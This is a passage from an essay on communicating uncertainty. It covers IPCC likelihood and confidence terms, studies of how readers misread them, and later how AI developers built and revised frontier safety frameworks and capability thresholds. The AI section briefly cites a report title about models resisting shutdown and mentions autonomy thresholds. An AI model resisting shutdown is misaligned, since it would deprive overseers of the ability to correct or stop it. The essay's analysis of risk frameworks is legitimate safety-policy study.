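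One group saw only the words. Another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

When the sentence contained no numbers, few people gave a range wholly inside the official one, even if they had the table. For "very likely", 3% of those who saw only the words did so, compared with 6% of those who also had the table. For "likely", the figures were 8% and 16%.

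The volunteers' best estimates were closer to the official ranges, though not for every term. The table below gives the medians, combining the two groups who saw no numbers in the sentences and the two who did.

| Term | Official range | Median without a range in the sentence | Median with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
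| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader took "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean the same thing. Individual answers varied widely around the medians, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

Readers take findings the IPCC calls likely to be less certain than the authors intended, and events it calls unlikely to be more probable. Someone who reads that a collapse of Atlantic Ocean currents is "very unlikely", and takes this to mean a 33% chance, is more alarmed than the authors meant them to be. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) concluded from this research that the IPCC's wording "sows doubt in the minds of the public", but that is true only of the findings the IPCC calls likely.

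The experiment may have exaggerated how much readers misunderstand the low-probability terms. To use each of the four main terms equally often, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, three of which then contained a double negative. One said it was very unlikely that heatwaves would *not* continue to become more frequent. A volunteer who lost track of the negatives could easily have given a high number. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the whole result.

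### Printing the range beside the word

The study tested a remedy, which was to put the numerical range beside the term in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The spread of values a typical volunteer considered possible for "very likely" shrank from 26 percentage points to 16. Fewer people put the terms in the wrong order, though half still did.

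Volunteers also noticed how wide the printed range was. Those who saw a narrower range for "very likely" gave a spread of 11 points, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range. Authors with unusually good evidence could therefore write "likely (80–90%)" and expect readers to notice the extra precision.

Later studies repeated the comparison with other people and texts. Budescu's team published a study of a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2012, then ran a survey in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the survey covered 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with the ranges printed in them or with access to the table. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC had intended.

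*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on 924 people, mostly Australians, using sentences from US intelligence reports. US intelligence agencies have their own official scale, on which "very likely" means 80–95%. The table compares how often people's best estimates fell inside the official range in each study.

| Study | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
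|---|---|---|
| Illinois volunteers, 2009 | 47% | 59% |
| US national sample, 2012 | 21% with words only, 19% with a table | 30% |
| 24 countries, 2014 | 27% with a table | 40% |
| Intelligence sentences, 2019 | 59% with words only, 64% with a table | 82% |

The benefit is fairly stable, at roughly 10 to 20 points. Overall scores vary much more, partly because the scales differ. The Illinois volunteers' median of 86% for "very likely" is wrong under the IPCC's definition but would be correct under the American intelligence one. The intelligence scale also has no overlapping categories, which Wintle and colleagues think makes it less confusing. A low score can therefore reflect an unusual official definition as well as careless reading.

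The separate table helps so little partly because people rarely open it. In the 24-country survey, participants clicked on the link about one time in eight. In the 2019 experiment, 47% of those offered a table opened it at least once, and those people opened it for only about two of the eight sentences.

Wintle and colleagues also measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone gives 1–15% for a term defined as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with a table, 40% with a definition that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word, and 66% with the range in brackets. Even among people who had used the table at least once, the average was only 44%.

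The way a range is printed may also affect how readers interpret the words. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's interpretations were less moderate when they saw both ends of a range ("66–100%") than when they saw only one (">66%"). The IPCC's 2010 definitions give both ends.

### Changing the definitions instead

If people persistently read "very likely" as less than 90%, the IPCC could change the definition to match. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built two scales of this kind from the answers of more than 300 Americans in the 24-country survey. For one scale, they plotted how many people chose each number as the best meaning of a term and put the boundary between neighbouring terms where their curves crossed. For the other, they also used the lowest and highest values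 people thought a term could have.

They then checked the new scales against British and Australian answers to the IPCC sentences. About a quarter of best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, while 40 to 50% fell within the ranges of the new scales. The article's text and table give slightly different figures, but both show a clear improvement. The gain is about as large as that from printing the ranges.

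The drawback of the new scales is their cruder vocabulary. "Likely" begins at 40 or 45%, so authors could use it for an event that will probably not happen. "Very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 15%, so it would group a one-in-a-thousand disaster with a one-in-eight one. Wintle and colleagues point out that averaging many people's answers always produces moderate definitions at the ends of the scale, and that institutions dealing with rare events may need separate words for those events. Printing the range avoids this problem because authors can keep an extreme category and tell readers exactly what it means.

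In a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication in Oslo in February 2016, Budescu recommended that the IPCC keep its seven main terms, move their boundaries towards ordinary usage, remove the overlaps and always print a numerical range with each term. Under his proposal, authors could narrow the default range when the evidence allowed, for example from 60–85% to 65–75% for "likely".

The IPCC still did not require a number beside each word in the Sixth Assessment, whose authors worked under the 2010 guidance note. After the 24-country results appeared, two IPCC authors gave opposite reactions to them in comments to Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporters for the news site SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC would do well to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason for change, because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had "raised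 any serious objection".

A lack of objections is poor evidence that people understood, because delegates can give a word different meanings without noticing. Moss and Schneider had warned that authors can do the same, and Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication".

Printing the numeric range beside a likelihood word adds no new claim, because the IPCC has already published a range for each word. This weakens the better argument against printing numbers, which is that they can suggest more precision than the science supports. A Canadian intelligence unit that wrote numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011 met the same resistance at first. According to the unit's own account, summarised by Wintle and colleagues, staff got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

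### How IPCC authors read their own scales

People who write IPCC reports should know the definitions better than the public does. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who were contributing to the Sixth Assessment and its special reports in 2018. The survey began with 346 respondents, but many skipped questions.

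Physical scientists used the confidence guidance most. Of those who answered, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. But only 16 physical scientists answered, so the exact figure means little. One respondent rated evidence and agreement separately and refused to use confidence levels, because the two could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

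Kause and colleagues then gave the experts combinations of evidence and agreement and asked for a confidence level. The experts gave higher ratings for stronger evidence and for greater agreement, and evidence affected the ratings slightly more. The guidance rules out giving a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% of the experts declined to give one in that case.

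The experts also gave numerical ranges for likelihood terms combined with confidence levels. The table shows how often an expert's whole range lay inside the official one.

| Wording | Experts' ranges inside the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

When the wording was paired with high confidence, the experts did far better than the Illinois volunteers had on a similar test, though half or more of their ranges still failed it. When it was paired with medium confidence, they gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They seem to have treated lower confidence as a reason to adjust the probability, as some IPCC authors did in 2001 and 2007 when they distrusted their models. But the official range for "likely" is the same at every confidence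 level. If an author has already allowed for doubts about the models when choosing "likely", colleagues who read it may allow for the same doubts again.

That reading is defensible, since people may well trust a figure less when the evidence behind it is weak. But the survey suggests that the people who write the reports have not settled the question themselves.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

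Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. "It is unlikely that the river will flood" draws attention to reasons why it won't, while "there is a small probability that the river will flood" draws attention to reasons why it might. The IPCC's terms for low probabilities all draw attention to why an event won't happen.

Negative terms are also harder to interpret consistently. In *Never Say 'Not'*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the Illinois data and found that negative wording had harmful effects. The double negatives in that experiment make the finding less secure, but Wintle and colleagues saw a similar pattern with intelligence sentences, where people's best estimates varied considerably more for the two "unlikely" terms than for the two "likely" terms.

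*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) tested whether negative and positive wording lead to different decisions. Fifty-five people, mostly students, played the role of a landslide expert in a computer game. Each read 48 forecasts, some with the IPCC's negative terms and some with positive equivalents, and decided each time whether to evacuate. Players took the two kinds of wording to convey similar probabilities, but they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions with the negative terms and 6% with the positive ones. They ordered more unnecessary evacuations with the positive terms, though, 31% against 17%.

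Whether the positive wording led to better decisions depends on the penalty for each mistake. A correct evacuation earned 20 points, an unnecessary one lost 5, and a missed one lost 50. Evacuating was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7%, so players earned more points with the positive terms despite making more mistakes. If an unnecessary evacuation had also lost 50 points, evacuating would have been worthwhile only when the chance was above about 42%, and the caution that positive wording encouraged would often have been wrong.

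*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 participants, on what people infer about the science behind a forecast. In one experiment, 53% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 26% when the scientist said "there is a small probability". In another, people looked at a chart of sea-level projections and chose a rise that fitted a given phrase. With "unlikely", 60% chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility".

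The 60% were not strictly wrong, because the IPCC's range for "unlikely" starts at 0%. But a coastal planner who thinks "unlikely" means that no model predicts the event may ignore a flood with a 25% chance of happening.

"The likelihood is low" had a weaker effect than "unlikely", but in the same direction. Most people completed it with reasons why the event would not happen, and 40% chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range. Of the phrases tested, it is the closest to the "very low" in AI developers' risk reports. But the experiment was about floods and climate projections, and people may respond differently when a company rates its own product.

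Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for low probabilities, and their results also support using numbers. When 802 people read an IPCC projection about 3°C of warming, those who saw "unlikely" estimated that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with it. The estimate was 59 for the positive phrase "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". All the groups were about equally concerned about climate change afterwards.

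### Translation

The IPCC publishes its assessments in six languages. *Lost in translation?* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) found that the Chinese version of the 2007 report translated "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible". When the researchers showed the word to 84 students in Shandong, 51% gave it a probability of zero. A Chinese reader could therefore have understood "unlikely", which the IPCC uses for probabilities of up to 33%, to mean no risk.

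The difference remained even when the translations were correct. The same students gave a median of 50% for the Chinese "likely" and 70% for "very likely", well below the official ranges. Only 6% of them put the seven terms in the IPCC's order, compared with 37% of 110 students in London. Harris and colleagues repeated the test in parks, where 20% of people in London and 9% in Jinan got the order right. None of these people saw the IPCC's definitions or read the terms in a full sentence, so the results show how people interpret the words alone.

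Budescu reported that printing the numerical range also made people's interpretations more alike across languages in the 24-country survey. Numbers need no translation, so a reader who saw "0–33%" beside the Chinese word for "impossible" would at least have noticed that the two didn't match.

### From the laboratory to the ministry

None of these experiments tested the ministers and officials for whom the IPCC writes its summaries. These readers may see the terms often, they have advisers, and those who attend approval sessions can ask the authors what a sentence means. The 27% rate of correct readings among the public in 24 countries may therefore not apply to them.

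Still, experience does not seem to solve the problem. Half or more of the IPCC experts' ranges fell at least partly outside the official ones. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who had learned to link particular words with particular numbers but still interpreted the words differently when the context changed. Harris and colleagues note that people also tend to read a probability word as stronger when the outcome is severe, and officials often read about severe outcomes. So the comparison between formats is more likely to apply to officials than the exact percentages are.

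The experiments also measured interpretations more often than decisions, and a misreading does not always change what someone does. The sea wall in the earlier example is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 10%. An official who reads "very likely" as 86% when the authors meant 95% will build the wall either way. But if the authors call the flood "very unlikely", its chance is below 10% by the official definition, and the wall is not worth building. An official who reads the term as the Illinois volunteers did would put the chance at 33%, or at 17% if the sentence included the range, and would build the wall in both cases.

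## A standard left unrevised, 2011 to 2026

The IPCC issued three versions of its uncertainty guidance in ten years and has not replaced the third, the 2010 note. Authors used that note for the Fifth Assessment of 2013 and 2014, for three special reports in 2018 and 2019, and for the Sixth Assessment, whose main volumes came out in 2021 and 2022. They used far more calibrated terms per page than earlier authors had, but they still disagreed about what the terms meant.

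### More ratings, less evidence on show

*Unleashing expert judgement in assessment* (2017), by Katharine Mach, Michael Mastrandrea and two colleagues, compares the calibrated terms in the 2007 reports with those in the Fifth Assessment. Mach and Mastrandrea had co-written the 2010 note, so they were partly checking their own work. *Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) summarises their results. Report authors used more calibrated terms in each report, increasingly preferred confidence to the other scales, and put fewer low-certainty findings in the Summaries for Policymakers. They also often wrote "robust evidence, high agreement" where they could have given a confidence level. Mach and colleagues attributed such choices to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences".

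Janzwood extended the count to the special reports on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and frozen regions, and included the full chapters as well as the summaries. The 2007 summaries had averaged 4.3 calibrated terms a page, compared with about 11 in the land and ocean summaries. Confidence terms made up 79% of the calibrated language in the 1.5°C summary, 94% in the land summary and more than 98% in the ocean summary.

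Ratings of evidence and agreement almost disappeared from the summaries, although authors still used them regularly in the chapters. The 1.5°C summary had none, and in the other two they made up 1.5% and 0.5% of the calibrated terms. The 2010 note had let authors print only the confidence level, against the InterAcademy Council's advice, and by 2019 nearly all of them did.

Low-certainty findings were also fairly common in the chapters and rare in the summaries. Janzwood interviewed 14 people about these patterns, most of them lead authors from four chapters of the land and ocean reports. They agreed that a summary should mainly present the most robust knowledge. One described asking of any low-confidence finding, "why are we having it in the SPM?" (the Summary for Policymakers). Another expected governments to ask the same thing. Leaving out most of these findings is understandable when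 space is short, but an official who reads only the summary will think the science is more settled than the chapters show.

Authors also merged findings when they wrote the summary, turning two separately rated claims into one broader claim with a single rating. Interviewees said this was common. Because confidence levels have no numbers, authors must judge the combined rating afresh instead of calculating it. Readers can check it only by finding both original claims.

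### What authors thought the scales meant

Most interviewees believed they could read the proper confidence level for each combination of evidence and agreement off the grid in the 2010 note, although the note fixes no such levels. Two interviewees thought that confidence added something personal. One explained that a confidence level commits the author to the judgement, whereas an author who rates the evidence is only describing the literature and can say "don't come to me if it turns out wrong".

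The disagreement about likelihood was deeper, and Janzwood describes it using a distinction that Wüthrich drew in 2017. The ocean report stated that Arctic sea ice had "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. Some people take this to mean that the authors are at least 90% sure, all things considered. Others take it to mean that a particular analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, and they treat trust in that analysis as a separate question. Most interviewees took the second view, but one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as expressing similar levels of trust.

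The disagreement affected what authors wrote. A team on the ocean report had enough data to calculate probabilities for its glacier projections but thought the models too simple, so it gave "medium confidence" and no likelihood. That follows the 2010 rule, though one author admitted that the team had not done this consistently. The Fifth Assessment had instead given both a confidence level and a likelihood for its finding about the warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years.

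Reserving ordinary words for technical use created another problem. One author often wanted to call something "likely" without having calculated a probability, and wrote "it is expected that" instead. This follows the rules, but the phrase has no defined meaning, so readers are no better off than they were before the IPCC had a scale. Other authors did not notice the problem and used "likely" anyway. The land report says that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" to sustain the growth of food production, apparently without a calculated probability.

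Several teams wrote their sections first and added calibrated terms once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's executive summary. One author had been strongly encouraged to end every section with a calibrated sentence. Interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time, which was worse for special reports because of their shorter schedules. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews are weak evidence about the physical scientists who use likelihood terms most.

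### An average of "medium"

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in Working Group I's volume of the Fifth Assessment. On a scale from 1 to 5, with "medium" as 3, the confidence ratings in the Summary for Policymakers averaged 3.3, and 59% of them were "low" or "medium". Of the likelihood ratings, 58% were "likely" or "unlikely". The terms at the two ends of either scale never made up more than 8% of the total.

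They called this tone "remarkably conservative", given how widely scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. They gave three causes: the guidance encourages authors to report uncertain outcomes, the climate has many poorly understood parts, and scientists under political attack become more cautious.

The average is weak evidence of excessive caution. Findings that authors state as facts carry no rating, so the most certain ones are missing from the count. A certain finding can also come with many uncertain ones. The 2013 summary stated as a fact that the combined influences on the climate since the Industrial Revolution had added energy to it. It then gave confidence ratings for ten separate influences. Two received "very high", two "high", five "medium" and one "low", which averages 3.5. Adding another poorly measured pollutant would have lowered the average without making anyone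 less sure about the total.

A better test of caution would compare the ratings with what later happened, as Pielke proposed for the 2007 likelihoods. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite studies that expected more warming or a higher minimum sea-level rise than the IPCC did, but those are rival projections rather than observed outcomes.

Their counts are more useful for comparing parts of the report. Average confidence was nearly the same in the chapters and the summaries, between 3.1 and 3.5, so Working Group I, unlike the special-report authors, does not seem to have filtered out its less certain findings. Working Group II supplied more of the special reports' experienced authors than either of the other groups, which may explain the difference.

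Herrando-Pérez and colleagues wanted numbers printed beside the verbal ratings and a separate top category for established facts. Their own article supports the request for numbers, because it misquotes the IPCC's rating of the 2035 glacier claim as "very likely", as *The New York Times* had done.

### Why the IPCC kept the note

The IPCC chose not to update the guidance before the Sixth Assessment. According to Janzwood, it wanted consistency with the Fifth, and the main justification was that authors already knew the existing system.

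A consistent scale lets readers compare reports. The 2010 note removed the numbers from the confidence scale, so a reader who finds "high confidence" in both the 2007 and 2013 reports cannot tell whether the science has changed or only the definition. Another new scale in 2021 would have disrupted comparisons a second time.

Familiarity is a weaker reason for keeping the standard. Among lead authors, 51% for the land report and 61% for the ocean report had not worked on the Fourth, Fifth or Sixth Assessment, so most had to learn the system anyway. Keeping the same words makes reports comparable only if authors use them in the same way. If one team writes "very likely" to express its own belief and another to report a model's output, readers can't see the difference from the unchanged definition.

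Mach and colleagues proposed one of the more disruptive revisions. They would abolish the confidence scale and replace ratings of evidence and agreement with five categories of scientific understanding: "limited", "emerging", "medium", "divergent" and "robust". The likelihood scale would stay the same. "Divergent" would show that a field is split, which "medium confidence" does not. But the categories do not form a ranking, so if a finding moved from "medium confidence" in one report to "divergent" in the next, readers could not tell whether the support for it had grown or weakened.

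The plan that Bradley, Helgeson and Hill later defended would keep both scales but tie confidence to the width of a probability range. From the same evidence, authors might have medium confidence that a flood has a 10 to 20% chance and high confidence that the chance is between 5 and 40%. An official could then choose between a more precise estimate and one held with more confidence. Authors would have to make several judgements instead of the single one they make now.

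Janzwood proposed smaller changes. The guidance would state that a likelihood is the result of a particular analysis and implies high confidence in that analysis, but not necessarily in the finding. Authors would add a confidence level for the finding itself. Each chapter team would decide at the start how to derive confidence levels from evidence and agreement, and publish its rule in the chapter. An additional review editor could monitor the wording.

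Some of these repairs have drawbacks. One interviewee thought that using both scales for the same claim would confuse writers and readers, and separate rules for each chapter would make chapters inconsistent with one another. But none of these repairs would change the vocabulary, and neither would printing the official range beside each likelihood word. The IPCC's reasons therefore justify keeping the scales, but they don't justify failing to give authors clearer instructions for using them.

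### Risk, and disasters that probably won't happen

In September 2020, IPCC authors issued new guidance on one word, "risk". *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden et al., 2020) defined it as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems. The Working Groups had used the word in different ways. In some studies of extreme weather, for example, it meant only the probability of an event, whether or not the event hurt anyone. Like the 2010 note, the new guidance did not go through formal IPCC review.

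Under the new definition, authors should not write "flood risk" if they mean only that floods will become more frequent. They must connect the floods to the people or ecosystems affected. If harm is certain, they should call it a trade-off, not a risk. For example, more air conditioning will raise electricity demand. The definition also covers risks from responses to climate change, such as the chance that a policy fails or has harmful side effects.

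Reisinger and colleagues asked authors to describe how large and how reversible the harm would be and how well researchers understand it. They asked for a probability only if authors could give one. Authors can also rate their confidence in a statement about the size of a risk. In "the risk to coral is high (medium confidence)", "high" describes the danger and "medium" the support for that judgement, so a reader can see if one changes without the other.

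The guidance also shows that a finding could still earn a high confidence rating by being vague, as the InterAcademy Council had complained of Working Group II's findings. Reisinger and colleagues compared "Risks to system X become high at Y degrees of warming" with "Further warming will increase risks to system X", and noted that authors may have high confidence in the second even if they have only medium confidence in how much the climate will change. They did tell authors that a risk description is more useful to readers the more clearly it states the harm, but they set no minimum for clarity.

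Unlikely disasters are harder to deal with, because the evidence about them is often poor. The 2007 authors left rapid ice-sheet flow out of their assessment and merely noted the omission, according to *Uncertainty*. The 2010 note encouraged authors to report extreme outcomes, and in 2013 Working Group I wrote that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above the "likely" range this century. Someone designing a levee can learn from this which danger to watch, but not how probable a collapse is.

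Authors tend to leave low-certainty findings out of summaries, which conflicts with the advice to report extremes. Janzwood's interviewees said that such a finding could still make it into a summary if policymakers had a particular interest in it and an author defended it vigorously. Whether an official hears about a possible catastrophe may therefore depend on who is present when the authors choose which findings to include.

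### Governments and the approved vocabulary

Government delegates have learned the vocabulary too. *Uncertainty* describes the session that approved Working Group I's summary, held online from 26 July to 6 August 2021. The Saudi delegation opened by pointing out places where the authors had not used calibrated language, and it raised the subject repeatedly. In one of several such objections, it confused "more than 50%" with "likely".

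Another concerned the word "unequivocally" in a headline statement about human influence on warming. The Saudi delegation objected to it, and India argued that the level of certainty differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, the group's co-chair, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact. The authors agreed, and the word stayed. The delegates agreed to name the atmosphere, ocean and land separately instead of referring to the "climate system", and the Saudi delegation accepted this after a small edit.

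The delegation also wanted to call a cause "main" instead of "dominant", because it said "dominant" was not a calibrated term. "Main" is not calibrated either, since both words describe how large a cause is, which neither IPCC scale measures.

Germany's delegate pushed in the other direction, asking why the authors had called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that the land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors explained that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference in the near term or if warming stayed low. The question was useful because the answer gave a scientific reason for the qualification.

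These exchanges suggest that standard terms make objections easier to raise but harder to win. A delegate can challenge an ordinary word such as "dominant" because it is not on the list, without disputing any evidence. But a delegate who wants "very likely" reduced to "likely" has to explain why the probability is below 90%, and the authors can answer by citing their chapter. If the terms were undefined, the two sides could bargain over adverbs indefinitely. In the cases described here, the scientific finding survived, and the main drawback was delay.

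How often this happens is less clear. Janzwood's interviewees said there was rarely much discussion of particular uncertainty terms in approval meetings, but these interviewees had worked on special reports with few likelihood ratings. *Uncertainty* draws selected examples from the negotiating record of one session. *Mapping and quantifying engagement levels of governments in IPCC approval meetings* (Hermansen, 2026) used language-processing software to measure how much governments engaged with two topics in the Sixth Assessment, and found that engagement varied by topic. Researchers could use a similar method to measure disputes over calibrated language.

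They would still miss the findings that authors withdrew in advance. According to *Uncertainty*, authors leave some contentious matters in the full report, where the text gets less scrutiny, and choose which statements they are prepared to defend in the summary. *Uncertainty* also suggests that authors use more confidence terms partly because they expect governments to ask for them. If so, some of the ratings that Janzwood counted were included to get a sentence through the meeting.

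### Systematic reviews and the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC's 2010 guidance note still appears to apply to the Seventh Assessment. Work on that assessment had already begun when Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, described the note as the basis for authors' confidence levels. In 2026 researchers were still proposing ways to improve its use.

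Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) made one such proposal in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, is a co-author. They argue that the note is hard to apply, and that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. They want authors who assess the measured effects of past policies to start from systematic reviews, in which researchers decide in advance how to search for studies and which ones to include, then evaluate every study that qualifies.

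Suppose a team is assessing whether carbon taxes have reduced emissions. At present its members might discuss the papers they know and settle on "medium evidence, high agreement". With a systematic review, they would have a list of all the studies that met the published criteria and an assessment of each study's quality. A critic could repeat the search and look for omissions. Miersch and colleagues suggest intermediate steps for cases where no systematic review exists. An earlier proposal by Miersch and Minx, *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, drew on the medical scale that Understanding Uncertainty had recommended after the 2010 review.

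The growth of climate research makes the choice of papers more important. Al Khourdajie reports that the studies cited by the IPCC amounted to about 60% of the indexed climate literature at the time of the First Assessment and about 15% by the Sixth. IPCC authors may be choosing the better papers, but readers can't tell unless the authors record how they choose.

Systematic reviews suit policies that many researchers have already measured, but help much less with a policy that no government has tried or an ice sheet that has not yet collapsed. Their advantage over Mach's plan is that authors could use them to assign the existing confidence levels, without learning new ones. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for its workshops on methods of assessment discusses systematic reviews and the evaluation of past policies, so the idea is at least on the organisation's agenda.

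A larger revision would have to compete for governments' attention with a dispute over the timetable. Some governments want all three Working Groups to finish their reports in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of progress, which ends in 2028. Others want more time to review the reports, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported, and both sides say their preference would help developing countries take part. The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules under discussion there.

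| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Working Group I would finish in April or May 2028 under every option, and outside experts have already reviewed its first draft. Davies (2026) reports in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3* that Chapter 2 alone received more than 4,000 comments, over twice as many as the 2007 chapter with the glacier error received across two drafts. Changing the scales now would require the group to rate every finding again while answering those comments. The slower schedules would give the other two groups more time, but if those two groups alone adopted new scales, readers would face different systems in different volumes, as they did in 2007.

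Governments have also delayed a wider review of the rules. The IPCC is supposed to review the principles and procedures for all its work every five years, but at Bangkok in March 2026 its members left this review to future sessions. On 4 December 2026 they agreed a budget for 2027 and deferred the AR7 timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

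New scales are therefore unlikely before the Eighth Assessment. Clearer instructions are still possible, because the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010) allowed each Working Group to add its own, more specific guidance.

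## How AI developers built and rewrote their risk levels, 2019 to 2026

The IPCC has kept the same guidance note since 2010. Anthropic published nine versions of its frontier safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, and Google DeepMind published four between May 2024 and April 2026. OpenAI was rewriting the second version of its framework when it released a model at the top of its scale in September 2026. Most of the levels in these frameworks describe what a model can do without estimating how likely it is to cause harm.

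### Model cards

The practice of publishing a document about each model owes much to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google. (She is not the Mitchell who graded climate findings with stars in 1990.) They wrote about models that sort things into categories, such as programs that detect smiles in photographs. Because a good average score can hide poor results for some groups of people, they proposed a short card with nine sections, including the model's intended uses and its training data.

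Card authors were to report uncertainty with the test results, explaining how they had calculated each figure, for example as the average of five runs, and how much it might vary. The sample card for a smile detector gave error rates by age and gender with 95% confidence intervals. The interval is usually wider for a group with few photographs in the test, so a small difference between that group and another may be due to chance.

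This works for errors that a developer can count, but not for how often a chatbot leads to a pandemic. A confidence interval around a model's score on a biology test covers only the noise in the score, not the larger doubt about whether a high score means that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help. The climate scientists at Maynooth would have called that doubt structural uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues also did not ask for an overall verdict on a model's danger. Developers introduced such verdicts when they began to write about catastrophes.

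### The first three scales

Anthropic released the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy used if-then rules, so that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had originally defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models.

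At first "ASL-3" referred both to models with certain dangerous abilities and to the safeguards those models needed. A model's abilities and safeguards can be at different levels, because a cautious company may put ASL-3 safeguards around a model that turns out to have only ASL-2 abilities.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which had four grades of Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI would grade each model in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion, once before safeguards and once after. It would release a model only if every grade after safeguards was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if none of those grades was Critical. The grades were called risk levels, though their definitions mostly described what a model could do or help someone do. A grade of "High" before safeguards was therefore close to a description of ability, and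 the same grade after safeguards described the danger that remained.

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 used critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition of these levels as those at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody takes measures to reduce it. Each level describes an ability, which the company chooses based on the harm it could lead to.

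None of the three scales included probabilities for its levels. By late 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks of this kind, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first among their common elements.

### OpenAI removes "Low" and "Medium"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, kept only the High and Critical levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it. OpenAI said it wanted two clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments. The Low and Medium levels it dropped had not required extra safeguards.

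However, the Low and Medium grades let outsiders see when a model had moved a step closer to High. Now models below High get no grade, whether they are far below it or just short of it.

OpenAI also stopped grading the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the 2023 rules, a model rated High needed safeguards that brought it down to Medium before release. The 2025 rules require such a model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but they provide no scale for judging this.

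Fortune (2025) reported the change as a loosening. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, or even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The comparison is a little unfair because the meaning of "High" had changed. The old release rule used it for a model that was still dangerous with its safeguards on, while the new one uses it for a model's ability before safeguards are considered. The clause about rivals does weaken the policy, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached Critical.

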